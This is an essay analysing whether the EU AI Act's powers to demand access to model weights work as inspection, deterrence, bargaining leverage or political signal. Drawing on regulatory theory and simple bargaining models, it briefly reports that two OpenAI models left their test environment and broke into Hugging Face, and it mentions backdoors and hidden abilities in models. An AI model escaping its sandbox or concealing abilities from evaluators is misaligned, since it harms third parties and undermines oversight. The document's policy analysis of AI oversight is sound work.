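# Legal powers to demand AI model weights: political signal, bargaining leverage or deterrent

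## The legal powers and the four purposes they might serve

An access power is a legal power to require an AI developer to open a model to a regulator. The leading example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models on the European market. Under a regulation the Commission adopted that July, this access can extend to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the Act's enforcement powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

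The right to demand weights does not give an agency the ability to understand them. A large model's weights are an enormous list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model would help someone build a weapon or whether its developer tested it honestly. An agency has to run the model and probe it while it runs, which takes computers, security and specialists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people a few days before the powers took effect. An agency's capacity gap is the difference between what it may lawfully demand and what it can analyse. If the gap is wide, the power may still have an effect, but it has to come from something other than analysis.

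### Weights, source code and depths of access

A developer trains a model by running programs that repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting its training data. The programs are source code, which people write and can read, so an inspector who has it can check how the developer trained the model or whether a safety filter described in a report exists. The weights determine what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further until its safeguards are gone. Someone who stole only the source code would still have to gather the data and pay for the training.

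*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels of increasing depth, called black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), the channel that software customers use. Most current third-party evaluations work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and alter activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing a prompt. The evaluator can also see gradients, which show how to change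 each weight to shift an output, and can retrain the model towards any goal.

The deeper methods matter because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a user might type. They may never find a dangerous ability, or a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internals revealed abilities that prompting had missed.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights, either through an API to its own servers or by having them work on its premises. With such hosted access, the evaluator uses or inspects the model on the provider's machines and no copy leaves them. A transfer of weights means delivering a copy to the regulator or its experts. Hosted access still carries some risk of theft, since activations and gradients can help a determined evaluator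 reconstruct parts of the model. The regulator must also trust that the model on the test server is the one the provider's customers use.

### The EU powers, from questions to fines

The powers apply to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the market. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and providers of the most capable ones have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model's reach or abilities could cause large-scale damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises providers. The substantive duties have applied since August 2025, but, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor, providers of models already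 on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Supervision begins with requests for documents and information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

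The European Commission's text of *Article 92* covers access to the model itself. After consulting a board of member-state representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers every general-purpose model, but the office normally has to ask for documents first. The second ground is systemic risk at Union level, which covers only the most capable models and does not require that earlier requests for information have failed. Such an evaluation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts who advise the office, though the words "in particular" allow the office to act without one. Christoph presents the powers as a sequence of escalating steps, which fits the compliance ground better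 than the risk ground, where the office could in principle go straight to the model.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Article 92(7) makes this dialogue optional, so the provider has no right to insist on it. Since 2025, the office has also held less formal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as a first tool of choice, with the formal powers kept for cases where dialogue is not enough.

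*Article 93* lets the European Commission act on its findings by requesting that a provider comply with certain duties, put mitigation measures in place, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may request mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. An agency that suspects such a risk but cannot complete a convincing evaluation therefore has no grounds to request mitigation. The two sides can get round this requirement by agreement. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this arrangement to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

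Published accounts conflict on the size of the fine for refusing access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that ignore information requests or deny access. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That ceiling applies to four kinds of conduct: breaching the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer information requests properly, failing to carry out measures, and failing to give access for an evaluation. The lower figure appears elsewhere in the Act. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's compliance guide, gives it as the ceiling for misleading information under a separate penalty scheme, and Christoph may have carried it over from there.

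Whether refusal carries a lower maximum fine than other breaches affects what a provider with something to hide would do. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of Alphabet's turnover is more than €9 billion. If fines for refusal were capped at a third of that, a company in serious breach could refuse, pay the smaller fine and save money. A single ceiling makes this much less attractive, but some incentive remains because the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of each infringement and might well fine a refusal less than the breach it concealed.

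### What the Commission may ask a provider to open

Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not use the word "weights". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the details, uses it in Article 2. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. A provider challenging a demand for weights in court would probably start by arguing that an implementing regulation cannot add to the law it implements. The Commission could answer that access to weights is one of the "further appropriate technical means".

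Under Article 2, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. Access may include APIs, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system during an interaction, which amounts to white-box access. It may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, so if the company's researchers can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, the Commission can ask for the same version. The list is open-ended. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

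The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they were looking for and could patch those weaknesses before the next round. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging measures, whereas the final version has only "disable".

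The one limit on all of this is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission wants to know whether a chatbot refuses requests for bomb recipes, an API is enough and a demand for weights would be hard to defend, but if it suspects that safety training has hidden an ability rather than removed it, it has reason to ask for internals. This limit is looser than the one on national authorities seeking the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, they must show that the code is necessary and that other tests and checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 92 has no such last-resort rule for source code or weights.

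"Access to model weights" need not mean that the Commission receives a copy. Article 2 does not mention delivering one, and several of its details point towards hosted access. The Commission may set minimum requirements for latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much traffic it can handle), which make sense mainly when the provider is running the model. The same is true of switching off the provider's logs, since a provider has no logs of what happens on someone else's computer.

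EU legislators write copying powers explicitly when they want them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office separate powers over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Under these powers, officials may enter business premises in the Union, take copies of data and records, and order companies to retain data. The provisions on models contain no comparable powers.

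Still, the wording does not forbid a transfer, and the Commission might argue for one if it had reason to distrust the provider's servers. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. A copy is hard to call strictly necessary where hosted access would answer the question. "A power to demand the weights" can therefore mean either hosted access or a transfer, and the transfer, which alarms companies more, has the weaker legal basis.

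### Four purposes

The purpose apparent from the text of the law is direct inspection, in which the agency looks inside the model and acts on what it finds. Evidence for this purpose would be an Article 92 decision requesting internal access, then a finding that prompts and documents could not have produced, and then a measure or a fine. An evaluation that used only an API would show that the AI Office was active, but it would be little evidence of the value of access to weights.

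Deterrence is the effect of possible detection and punishment on how a provider behaves and reports. Suppose a provider gains an amount G by submitting a misleading safety report, perhaps because it can release the model a month earlier. Let p be the probability that the Commission finds out and punishes it, and F the fine. A provider that cares only about money will report honestly if p × F is greater than G. With F at €9 billion, even a 1 percent chance of being caught and punished means an expected fine of €90 million. The capacity gap weakens deterrence by lowering p, and if p is zero, the size of F makes no difference. But the provider acts on its own estimate of p, which has to cover a long period. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years, so a company that misreports in 2026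 has to guess what the Commission will be able to detect in 2031.

It would be evidence of deterrence if providers corrected their reports, tested more or disclosed incidents sooner once the powers applied, especially on matters that only internal access could expose. False answers under Article 91 already carry the same maximum penalty, so a general improvement in paperwork might have nothing to do with the threat of weight inspection.

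A threatened demand can also work as leverage if a provider makes concessions in negotiation to avoid it. The agency's skill matters less here, because the pressure comes from the engineers' time, delay and risk of a leak that compliance would involve. The provider also faces larger threats. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, which can include keeping a model off the market. Evidence of leverage would be a concession that a provider refused before the threat and granted after it, such as longer testing time, deeper API access or a binding commitment under Article 93. The compliance dialogues had already been running for a year before the powers applied, so they provide at least a baseline for comparison.

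Finally, the power may be a signal, meaning that it affects what voters, allies or other governments believe, whether or not anyone uses it. It would be evidence of this if politicians cited the power as proof of control or other countries copied the wording. Disuse alone would not be evidence, because deterrence and leverage also work best when the agency never has to carry out its threat. Funding is a better test. The Digital Omnibus added a sentence to the Act under which the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the sentence does not itself provide any money. Legislators who meant the power for inspection would be expected to go on to fund posts, computers and secure rooms, while those who mainly wanted to be seen to have it would not need to.

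## The case that the powers are mainly a political signal

On a sceptical reading, Article 92 was mainly a signal to voters. In late 2023, EU legislators faced public worry about a technology that nobody knew how to inspect properly. Building a real inspectorate would have been expensive and started a fight with the companies. Giving the Commission a right to examine any model cost almost nothing, and it let legislators tell voters that somebody was in charge. If that is right, the power achieved most of its purpose on the day it became law, and it hardly matters whether anyone at the AI Office can make sense of a model's weights.

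This may sound cynical, but political scientists have been describing the same pattern in other fields since the 1960s.

### Laws that reassure

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, Edelman (1960) tried to explain why people who stand to gain from business regulation so often stay quiet when it fails to deliver. Part of his answer is that people can want resources from a policy, such as lower prices, but can also want symbols, meaning signs that someone has a threat under control. A statute can provide the symbols without the resources, and people who feel reassured stop pressing for the resources.

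Edelman expanded the argument in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1985, first published in 1964), whose main passages are quoted in Arnold Kling's Econlib essay *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman argued that small organised groups have precise information and pursue specific, tangible benefits, while large unorganised groups have vague information and respond to signs of protection. Regulation can satisfy both at once, and the organised groups may end up taking more than they could have without it, because nobody is watching any more. For example, he said the US Federal Communications Commission stressed its duty to the public most emphatically in decisions that let control of broadcasting become more concentrated. He also claimed that the provisions of a statute that shift the fewest resources tend to get the most publicity.

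All of this could also be true of a law that simply failed. Newig (2003), in *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung*, a study of German environmental law, distinguishes symbolic laws from failed ones by what legislators expected when they passed them. A law is symbolic if they expected it to achieve little in substance but to benefit them politically, for example by relieving pressure to act. Newig looks for evidence of these expectations in interviews and in the law itself, for instance in whether its rules suit its stated goal and whether authorities can monitor and punish violations. The charge against Article 92 is that it fits one of Newig's types of symbolic law, the "programmed enforcement deficit", in which the gap between rule and enforcement is there from the start.

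Newig assumes that politicians, companies and voters all pursue their own interests, and on that basis hypothesizes that legislators are more likely to pass symbolic laws when the public demands action but the available solutions cost more than they are worth. Legislators are also more likely to do so when they can please one side with the text and the other with inaction, when the subject is too complex for voters to judge results, and when the law binds a large and varied group.

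Newig (2007), in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, compares a symbolic German law, the Summer Smog Act of 1995, with the Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants of 1983. Before the Smog Act, polls had found large majorities in favour of speed limits on smoggy days, but the car industry opposed even temporary limits because it feared setting a precedent. Press coverage of smog fell abruptly once the act had passed. The 1983 ordinance also followed public alarm, over dying forests, but Newig treats it as the model of a non-symbolic law, so public alarm does not by itself lead to symbolic law.

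General-purpose AI meets most of Newig's conditions. Inspection is expensive, the companies and the worried public want different things, and hardly any voters could tell a good model evaluation from a bad one. The condition about a large and varied group fits badly, because there are only a few dozen important providers. In that respect they are more like the operators of big power stations than Germany's motorists. But an inspector can measure the sulphur dioxide coming out of a chimney, and there is no equally settled way to measure what a model might do if misused.

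### How "including source code" entered the Act

The access power came late in the negotiations. The Council, which represents member states, had proposed rules for general-purpose AI systems, while Parliament had proposed rules for the "foundation models" those systems are built on. On 28 November 2023, the Council's Presidency sent member states' ambassadors a compromise. The document, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), argued that the new rules for models would need more centralised enforcement.

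The draft already contains most of Article 92. It has the two grounds for an evaluation, the outside experts, the optional structured dialogue and a fine for refusing access, though the percentage is left blank. But it allows access through APIs or "other appropriate technical means and tools enabling remote access". It does not mention source code, and "remote access" suggests that evaluators would connect to a model on the provider's own servers.

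The negotiators had the word "weights" available. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from 6 December, would have exempted open-source models from most duties if their developers published the parameters, "including the weights". Ambassadors endorsed a full text of the Act on 2 February 2024, in which the evaluation power appears as *Article 68j Power to Conduct Evaluations* (2024). In the regulation of 13 June 2024, the phrase "enabling remote access" is gone and the clause ends with "including source code". The negotiators worked in private, and these drafts don't show who proposed the change or why.

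This is probably the best textual evidence for the sceptics. Most people think of source code as the inside of software, so a right to see it sounds like complete control. But we might expect someone planning an inspection to list the weights. The drafters may, however, simply have borrowed the phrase from the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. Dropping "remote" also had a practical effect, because providers could otherwise have argued that the law allows only hosted access.

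The closest thing to a statement of purpose is the Presidency's case for the AI Office as a whole. The office would be the first body in the world with power to enforce rules on general-purpose models, and would therefore become "an international reference point for AI governance", according to the Council of the European Union. That is openly a signal to other governments. But the Presidency at least knew that the office would need expertise and ways to evaluate models, because the same document would have required the Commission to develop expertise in AI and asked the scientific panel to help develop evaluation tools and methods.

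The mention of weights was introduced in the procedural rules. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the draft of those rules already listed source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. In the final regulation, the European Commission says it specifies the means of access for legal certainty and proportionality, reasons that have little appeal to voters.

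### Testing Article 92

The theory is useful only if it could be wrong about a particular law. Article 92 passes each test below if it looks like a rule that somebody meant to use rather than a political signal.

Of Newig's tests, the access power in Article 92 most clearly passes the one that checks each law for means of control and sanction, because a provider that refuses access risks a heavy fine. Legislators who wanted the power to stay unused could easily have left out the fine.

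The Act fails on money because it promises the AI Office adequate resources without providing them. The Council of the European Union was already looking for savings in 2023. Its Presidency wanted to house the office inside the Commission to make the best use of resources, and a draft recital proposed building up expertise partly through existing bodies such as EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme. The lack of funding counts less against the Act than it would against some national laws, since the EU decides spending in a separate budget procedure. The later actions of the Commission and the budget authorities are better evidence than the wording of the Act.

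The powers partly pass the test on methods. The implementing regulation has more practical detail than one would expect of a gesture. Besides the rules on access, it has rules for choosing outside experts. When the European Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must look at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's security arrangements, and the provider may object to the choice. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts to avoid running a new selection each time. But the articles on access and experts do not set out what an evaluator should do with a set of weights or what result would amount to proof of systemic risk. This omission is defensible, because any test written into a regulation in 2026 might be useless by 2028, but it leaves the hardest part of the job undone.

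The audience test gives different results for the enforcement system and the clause on weights. On 2 August, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that the change made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator", almost exactly the status that the Presidency had hoped for in 2023. Commission officials have also presented the powers to the public as proof that the Act has force. On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), Regnier replied that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand mitigation and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models.

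In the quoted remarks, Regnier spoke of recall, which any listener understands, and did not mention weights or source code. The word "weights" appears in a procedural regulation that few people outside the companies, their lawyers and the specialist press will read. That is a poor place for legislators and officials to put a demand meant to impress voters. Taken literally, Edelman's rule about publicity would suggest that the clause matters, though a provision can also be obscure because nobody plans to use it. Christoph's commentary fits the rule better. It calls information requests the foundation of the enforcement system but singles out access to the model, including source code, as the most significant part of the evaluation power.

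No use of Article 92 has been reported so far, though the article does not require the AI Office to publish anything after an evaluation. In Cornelißen's timeline of the first six weeks, the office sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers and the EU's cybersecurity agency tested two advanced models, but there was no decision under Article 92. The Commission would not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request, and Regnier would not give the date on which OpenAI had filed its incident report. Protecting companies' secrets justifies some of this silence, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the power is being used without publicity or not at all.

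The office is also free not to act, since Article 92 provides that it "may" conduct evaluations. Member states seem to want it to have this discretion. During the 2026 revision of the Act, they considered a draft that would have obliged the office to open proceedings over certain AI systems whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, the next draft made this optional. The change did not concern Article 92, but it fits the view that governments want the office to have powers more than they want it to use them.

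### Replies to the sceptics

The mixed results can still fit the case for a political signal, because a law can be partly symbolic. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, argues that every law has some symbolic side and that a single norm can be mainly symbolic within a law that otherwise works. On this account, a norm is mainly symbolic only if it has a symbolic meaning that at least part of the community values and there is evidence that people do not obey it, that authorities do not apply it or that it misses its goals. Article 92's symbolic meaning is easy to show, but evidence of failure is harder to find a few months after the power took effect, and six weeks without a published decision is weak evidence.

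Fernández Blanco also denies that symbolic laws are always deliberate, and Newig suggests that citizens are sometimes willing to be deceived. The legislators of 2023 may have sincerely believed that the expertise would be in place before the power took effect. Germany's waste law of 1994 achieved almost as little as the Summer Smog Act but was less symbolic, because its makers had thought it would work. If Article 92 goes unused for lack of staff, it may be an honest mistake like the waste law.

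Resistance to a power may be a sign that it is more than a symbol. Kling's essay on Econlib applied Edelman to Elizabeth Warren's role in a new US consumer finance agency, which Kling expected to soothe the public while banks carried on as before. A reader replied that banks would hardly be fighting Warren if the appointment meant nothing. Similarly, the Commission narrowed the logging clause in the AI rules between the draft and the final version, which suggests that someone had thought about what would happen during a real evaluation. This is weak evidence, however, since companies' lawyers tend to contest everything.

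Even a pure signal can have effects. Other governments may copy the power, and some of them may have more engineers than the AI Office does. A specialist choosing between jobs may prefer an agency that has the right to inspect the most advanced models. In court, a provider that refuses access will have to argue against a text that explicitly mentions weights, whereas under the 2023 draft it could have offered only a remote connection. Schwitters (2016) describes a school of legal theory that treats law as a "reservoir of arguments", where legislators write general clauses and others fill them in. "Further appropriate technical means" is one such clause, and two years later the Commission filled it in with a list that includes weights.

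The most important reply is that enacting a power before an agency has the capacity to use it may lead the agency to build that capacity. An agency will struggle to justify hiring people who can analyse weights if it has no right to see any. Once it has that right, people will ask after every incident why it isn't using it, and the agency can respond by asking for money. The sceptics expect the reverse. Newig warns that a symbolic law can block real measures, because people stop working on a problem that appears solved, or at least under control.

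So far, the reassurance does not seem to be working well. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Benifei also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A politician who had only wanted a symbol would have little reason to draw attention to its disuse. Benifei is only one legislator, and calling for action is easy. But German newspapers stopped covering smog after 1995, whereas the AI Act's own negotiator was still complaining in the summer of 2026. The complaint also points to a problem that better analysts would not solve, since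 a right to examine a model is of little help to an agency that does not know anything has gone wrong.

Newig also expects an issue quieted by a symbolic law to return once better solutions exist. For access to weights, those solutions would be better tools for working out what a model can do from its internals. If such tools arrive, the AI Office will at least already have permission to use them. It took from November 2023 to August 2026 for the power to go from a draft to one the Commission could enforce.

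## The case that the powers are bargaining leverage

A demand for model weights can hurt a provider even if the AI Office would learn nothing from the weights. Most companies would agree to something smaller to avoid the cost, the delay and the risk of a leak. If so, the office may really want the smaller concession, such as a few weeks of testing on the company's own servers, and the power to demand weights makes the company agree to it.

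The powers are harder to use as leverage than as a political signal, which only requires voters to know little more than that the powers exist. Leverage has to work on a few dozen companies with good lawyers, and these companies will ask whether the Commission would really demand their weights and what would happen if they refused.

### Threats that work when nobody carries them out

Some threats only tell the other side what one would do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will match a competitor's price cut. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, was more interested in threats that would also hurt the person making them, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The union would rather not strike, even if the employer refuses, but it wants the employer to believe the threat and raise pay so that no strike happens. Schelling concluded that a threat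 is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Threatening prison for overtime parking would deter drivers without anyone being jailed, as long as they believed it.

When an agency cannot analyse weights, demanding them is like the union's strike. The demand would take staff time, probably lead to a court case, and teach the agency little. The agency would much rather the provider gave in first.

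In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) applied similar reasoning to business regulation. They described an "enforcement pyramid", with persuasion at the bottom, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. A regulator starts at the bottom, climbs only when a firm refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when the firm starts cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the more severe the penalty at the top, the more a regulator can do at the bottom. They called an agency with severe powers and a gentle manner a "benign big gun".

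The idea grew out of a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group of which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence. A lawyer for a consumer group described the tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". But Braithwaite acknowledged in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than others. Enforcement statistics would look the same whether an agency left its powers unused because firms behaved well or because it had grown too friendly with them.

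A severe power can also backfire. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, a later article, rejects the benign big gun as a general theory of how to regulate social action. It cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues in which nonviolent resistance to regimes was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and a violent fringe made nonviolent movements less effective. The finding applies only loosely to an AI regulator, whose harshest options are fines and recalls, but it suggests that a harsher option can make gentler ones less effective.

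A single drastic power is weak even if using it would not backfire. If a regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, the station knows it can get away with minor breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite imagined five offences of rising seriousness and only two penalties, suited to the third and fourth. The public would think both penalties too harsh for the first two offences and too lenient for the fifth, so a firm could commit small offences safely and might even profit from the worst one.

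The AI Office would have this problem if it could only demand a full copy of the weights, but the EU rules let the Commission escalate in steps. It can ask for an API, then for access to internals, and only then for weights, and it can set a fine anywhere up to the ceiling. Schelling recommended splitting a large threat into a series of smaller ones, because carrying out the first few does the threatener little harm and makes the rest believable. An agency that has already insisted on API access, and got it, is more likely to be believed when it threatens to demand the weights.

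### A simple model of the provider's choice

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model of polluters who enter voluntary agreements because a legislature might otherwise act. A much simpler version fits access to AI models. Suppose the AI Office informally asks a provider for hosted access, which would cost the provider an amount s. If the provider says no, there is a chance p that the Commission formally demands the weights, and in that case the provider loses L. Since the provider would choose the cheaper way out, L is the smaller of two amounts: the cost of complying with the demand and the expected fine for refusing it. A provider that cares only about money will grant hosted access if

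s < p × L

Suppose, purely for illustration, that hosted access costs the provider €5 million, complying with a formal demand costs €200 million and the expected fine for refusing is €500 million. L is then €200 million, so the provider should grant hosted access even if it thinks a formal demand is unlikely, as long as p is above 5/200, or 2.5 percent.

The threshold is higher for smaller companies. If a provider's worldwide turnover is €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million, which caps L at that amount and raises the threshold to about 17 percent. The threat of a fine therefore works best on the richest companies. But paying the fine might not end the matter for a small company, since the Commission could ask again or, where necessary and appropriate, restrict the model.

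The formula does not include the agency's ability to analyse weights. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or say what it would have found inside. An agency needs skill to detect a false report, but not to notice a refusal. It can therefore have leverage even if it lacks the capacity to inspect weights usefully, which is the argument's main attraction for an agency with a 36-person evaluation unit.

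The model leaves out two things that weaken leverage. First, a concession helps the provider only if it lowers the chance of a formal demand. Suppose that chance is 4 percent if the provider refuses hosted access and 2 percent if it agrees. Agreeing then saves it an expected €4 million but costs €5 million, so it refuses. An agency that wants concessions therefore has to make believable promises of restraint as well as believable threats. Schelling compared this to a company's "right" to be sued, which helps the company borrow because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue.

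The other is that hosted access may reveal a breach. If a provider expects the testers to find one, s includes the fine and could easily run to hundreds of millions. The providers with the most to hide are then the least likely to accept the informal offer. The agency would get most of its concessions from companies it had less reason to worry about, although it would at least learn from a refusal where to look next.

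### Whether a provider would believe the threat

A provider will estimate p partly by asking what the Commission would gain from the weights. If the Commission would gain nothing, the capacity gap matters again. Once the provider has refused, the threat has failed, and the Commission has to choose between an expensive fight over weights it cannot use and quietly dropping the matter. Schelling pointed out that both sides want a way out of the threat at this stage, and the provider can foresee this.

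The Commission might still follow through to protect its reputation. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has to think about all its future accidents. The Commission supervises dozens of providers, and if it backed down with one, it would lose standing with the rest. But following through protects its reputation only if the other providers hear about it, and the Commission's silence about its formal requests makes that harder. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that news of a severe punishment would spread through an industry by word of mouth anyway. That seems likely in an industry this small, though news that the Commission had backed down would spread just as fast.

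Schelling also advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement about when to carry it out, because the other side will expect them to use any loophole. Article 92 gives the AI Office a lot of discretion, since no fixed event obliges it to demand anything. This lets the office avoid pointless disputes, but a provider can always imagine it finding a respectable reason to do nothing.

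Providers can make threats and commitments of their own. A company could announce that it will never open its weights to any government, so that giving in would embarrass it publicly. It could argue that if it opened its weights to Brussels, it would have to open them to everyone else, a defence that Schelling considered universal in bargaining. It could also hold its next model back from the European market. If both sides publicly commit to incompatible positions, they end up in a stalemate that neither wanted.

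A court might also ask why the Commission needs the weights. Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, a request for access must state its purpose and reasons, and the fine for refusal covers access "with a view to conducting an evaluation". A provider could argue that an office that cannot evaluate weights cannot be requesting them for that purpose, and that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission's best answer would probably be to appoint outside experts before demanding the weights and to explain what they planned to do. Refusing would still be risky, because the Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

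A provider that refuses a demand does gain time. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and, under the Commission's implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. Sales can continue in the meantime unless the Commission orders interim measures or restricts the model.

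Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency with big, rarely used powers is especially vulnerable to losing the first case in which it uses them. A defeat over weights would lower every provider's estimate of p at once, while one well-known victory might keep it high for years. This gives the Commission a reason to begin with a demand it can easily justify, even if a demand for weights would frighten companies more.

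A regulator with weak powers can bluff for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on Keith Hawkins's research on British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten polluters with little more than tiny fines. The inspectors talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make each step towards prosecution look inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a fragile bluff would last long in the more litigious United States. It would probably not last long with AI companies either.

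In this model, repeated bluffing can quickly destroy credibility. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Commission is serious, where a serious Commission carries out half its threats and a bluffing one carries out none. Then p is 5 percent, and the provider grants hosted access. If the provider then sees another company ignore a threat without consequence, the chance that the Commission is serious falls, by Bayes' rule, to about 5.3 percent and p to 2.6 percent, just above the threshold. After a second ignored threat, p falls to about 1.4 percent and the provider stops cooperating. These numbers are also illustrative, but when an agency's reputation is already doubtful, a few empty threats can be enough to end cooperation.

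Another difficulty is that officials who want a larger budget have to tell politicians that they lack staff, and the companies will hear this too. In 1987, the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal complained that gaps in its legislation had made it a "toothless tiger". Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters then stopped fearing the considerable powers the tribunal still had. The European Commission has been more careful, at least in its official guidance, which states that the AI Office has set up the structures and competencies it needs to use its powers.

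A threat can fail even when everyone believes it. Meyer's discussion paper for the London School of Economics examined self-regulation in intermodal transport, where freight travels by several means, such as ship, rail and road. The Commission threatened to legislate, the industry found the threat very credible and other conditions were favourable, yet the threat did not produce the self-regulation that theory predicted. The comparison is imperfect, because an industry's members have to agree on rules, whereas a single AI provider can decide alone to open its model. Still, the case suggests that p is not the only thing that matters.

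### Where EU procedure leaves room for a bargain

The AI Act allows a structured dialogue before a request for information, access or measures. The dialogue before an access request is the natural place to bargain over a model, because a provider that has to explain why its testing was limited can easily offer to do more testing or let someone else do it.

The AI Office prefers compliance dialogues to using its formal powers. Before August, the European Commission said the office would continue these dialogues, and if anything intensify them, once the powers applied. This approach closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion and keep punishment in reserve. But we would expect the same from an office that hoped never to use its powers.

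The office has good reason to keep the threat in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite reported that nursing-home inspectors who acted as friendly persuaders got more information than those who acted like police, and that staff often told them where the problems were. An evaluator working on a provider's servers depends on similar help, such as an engineer mentioning that an earlier version of the model behaved differently. If the office opened every meeting by talking about fines, it would hear less. But an unspoken threat leaves little evidence, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether the provider made a concession because of the threat or would have made it anyway.

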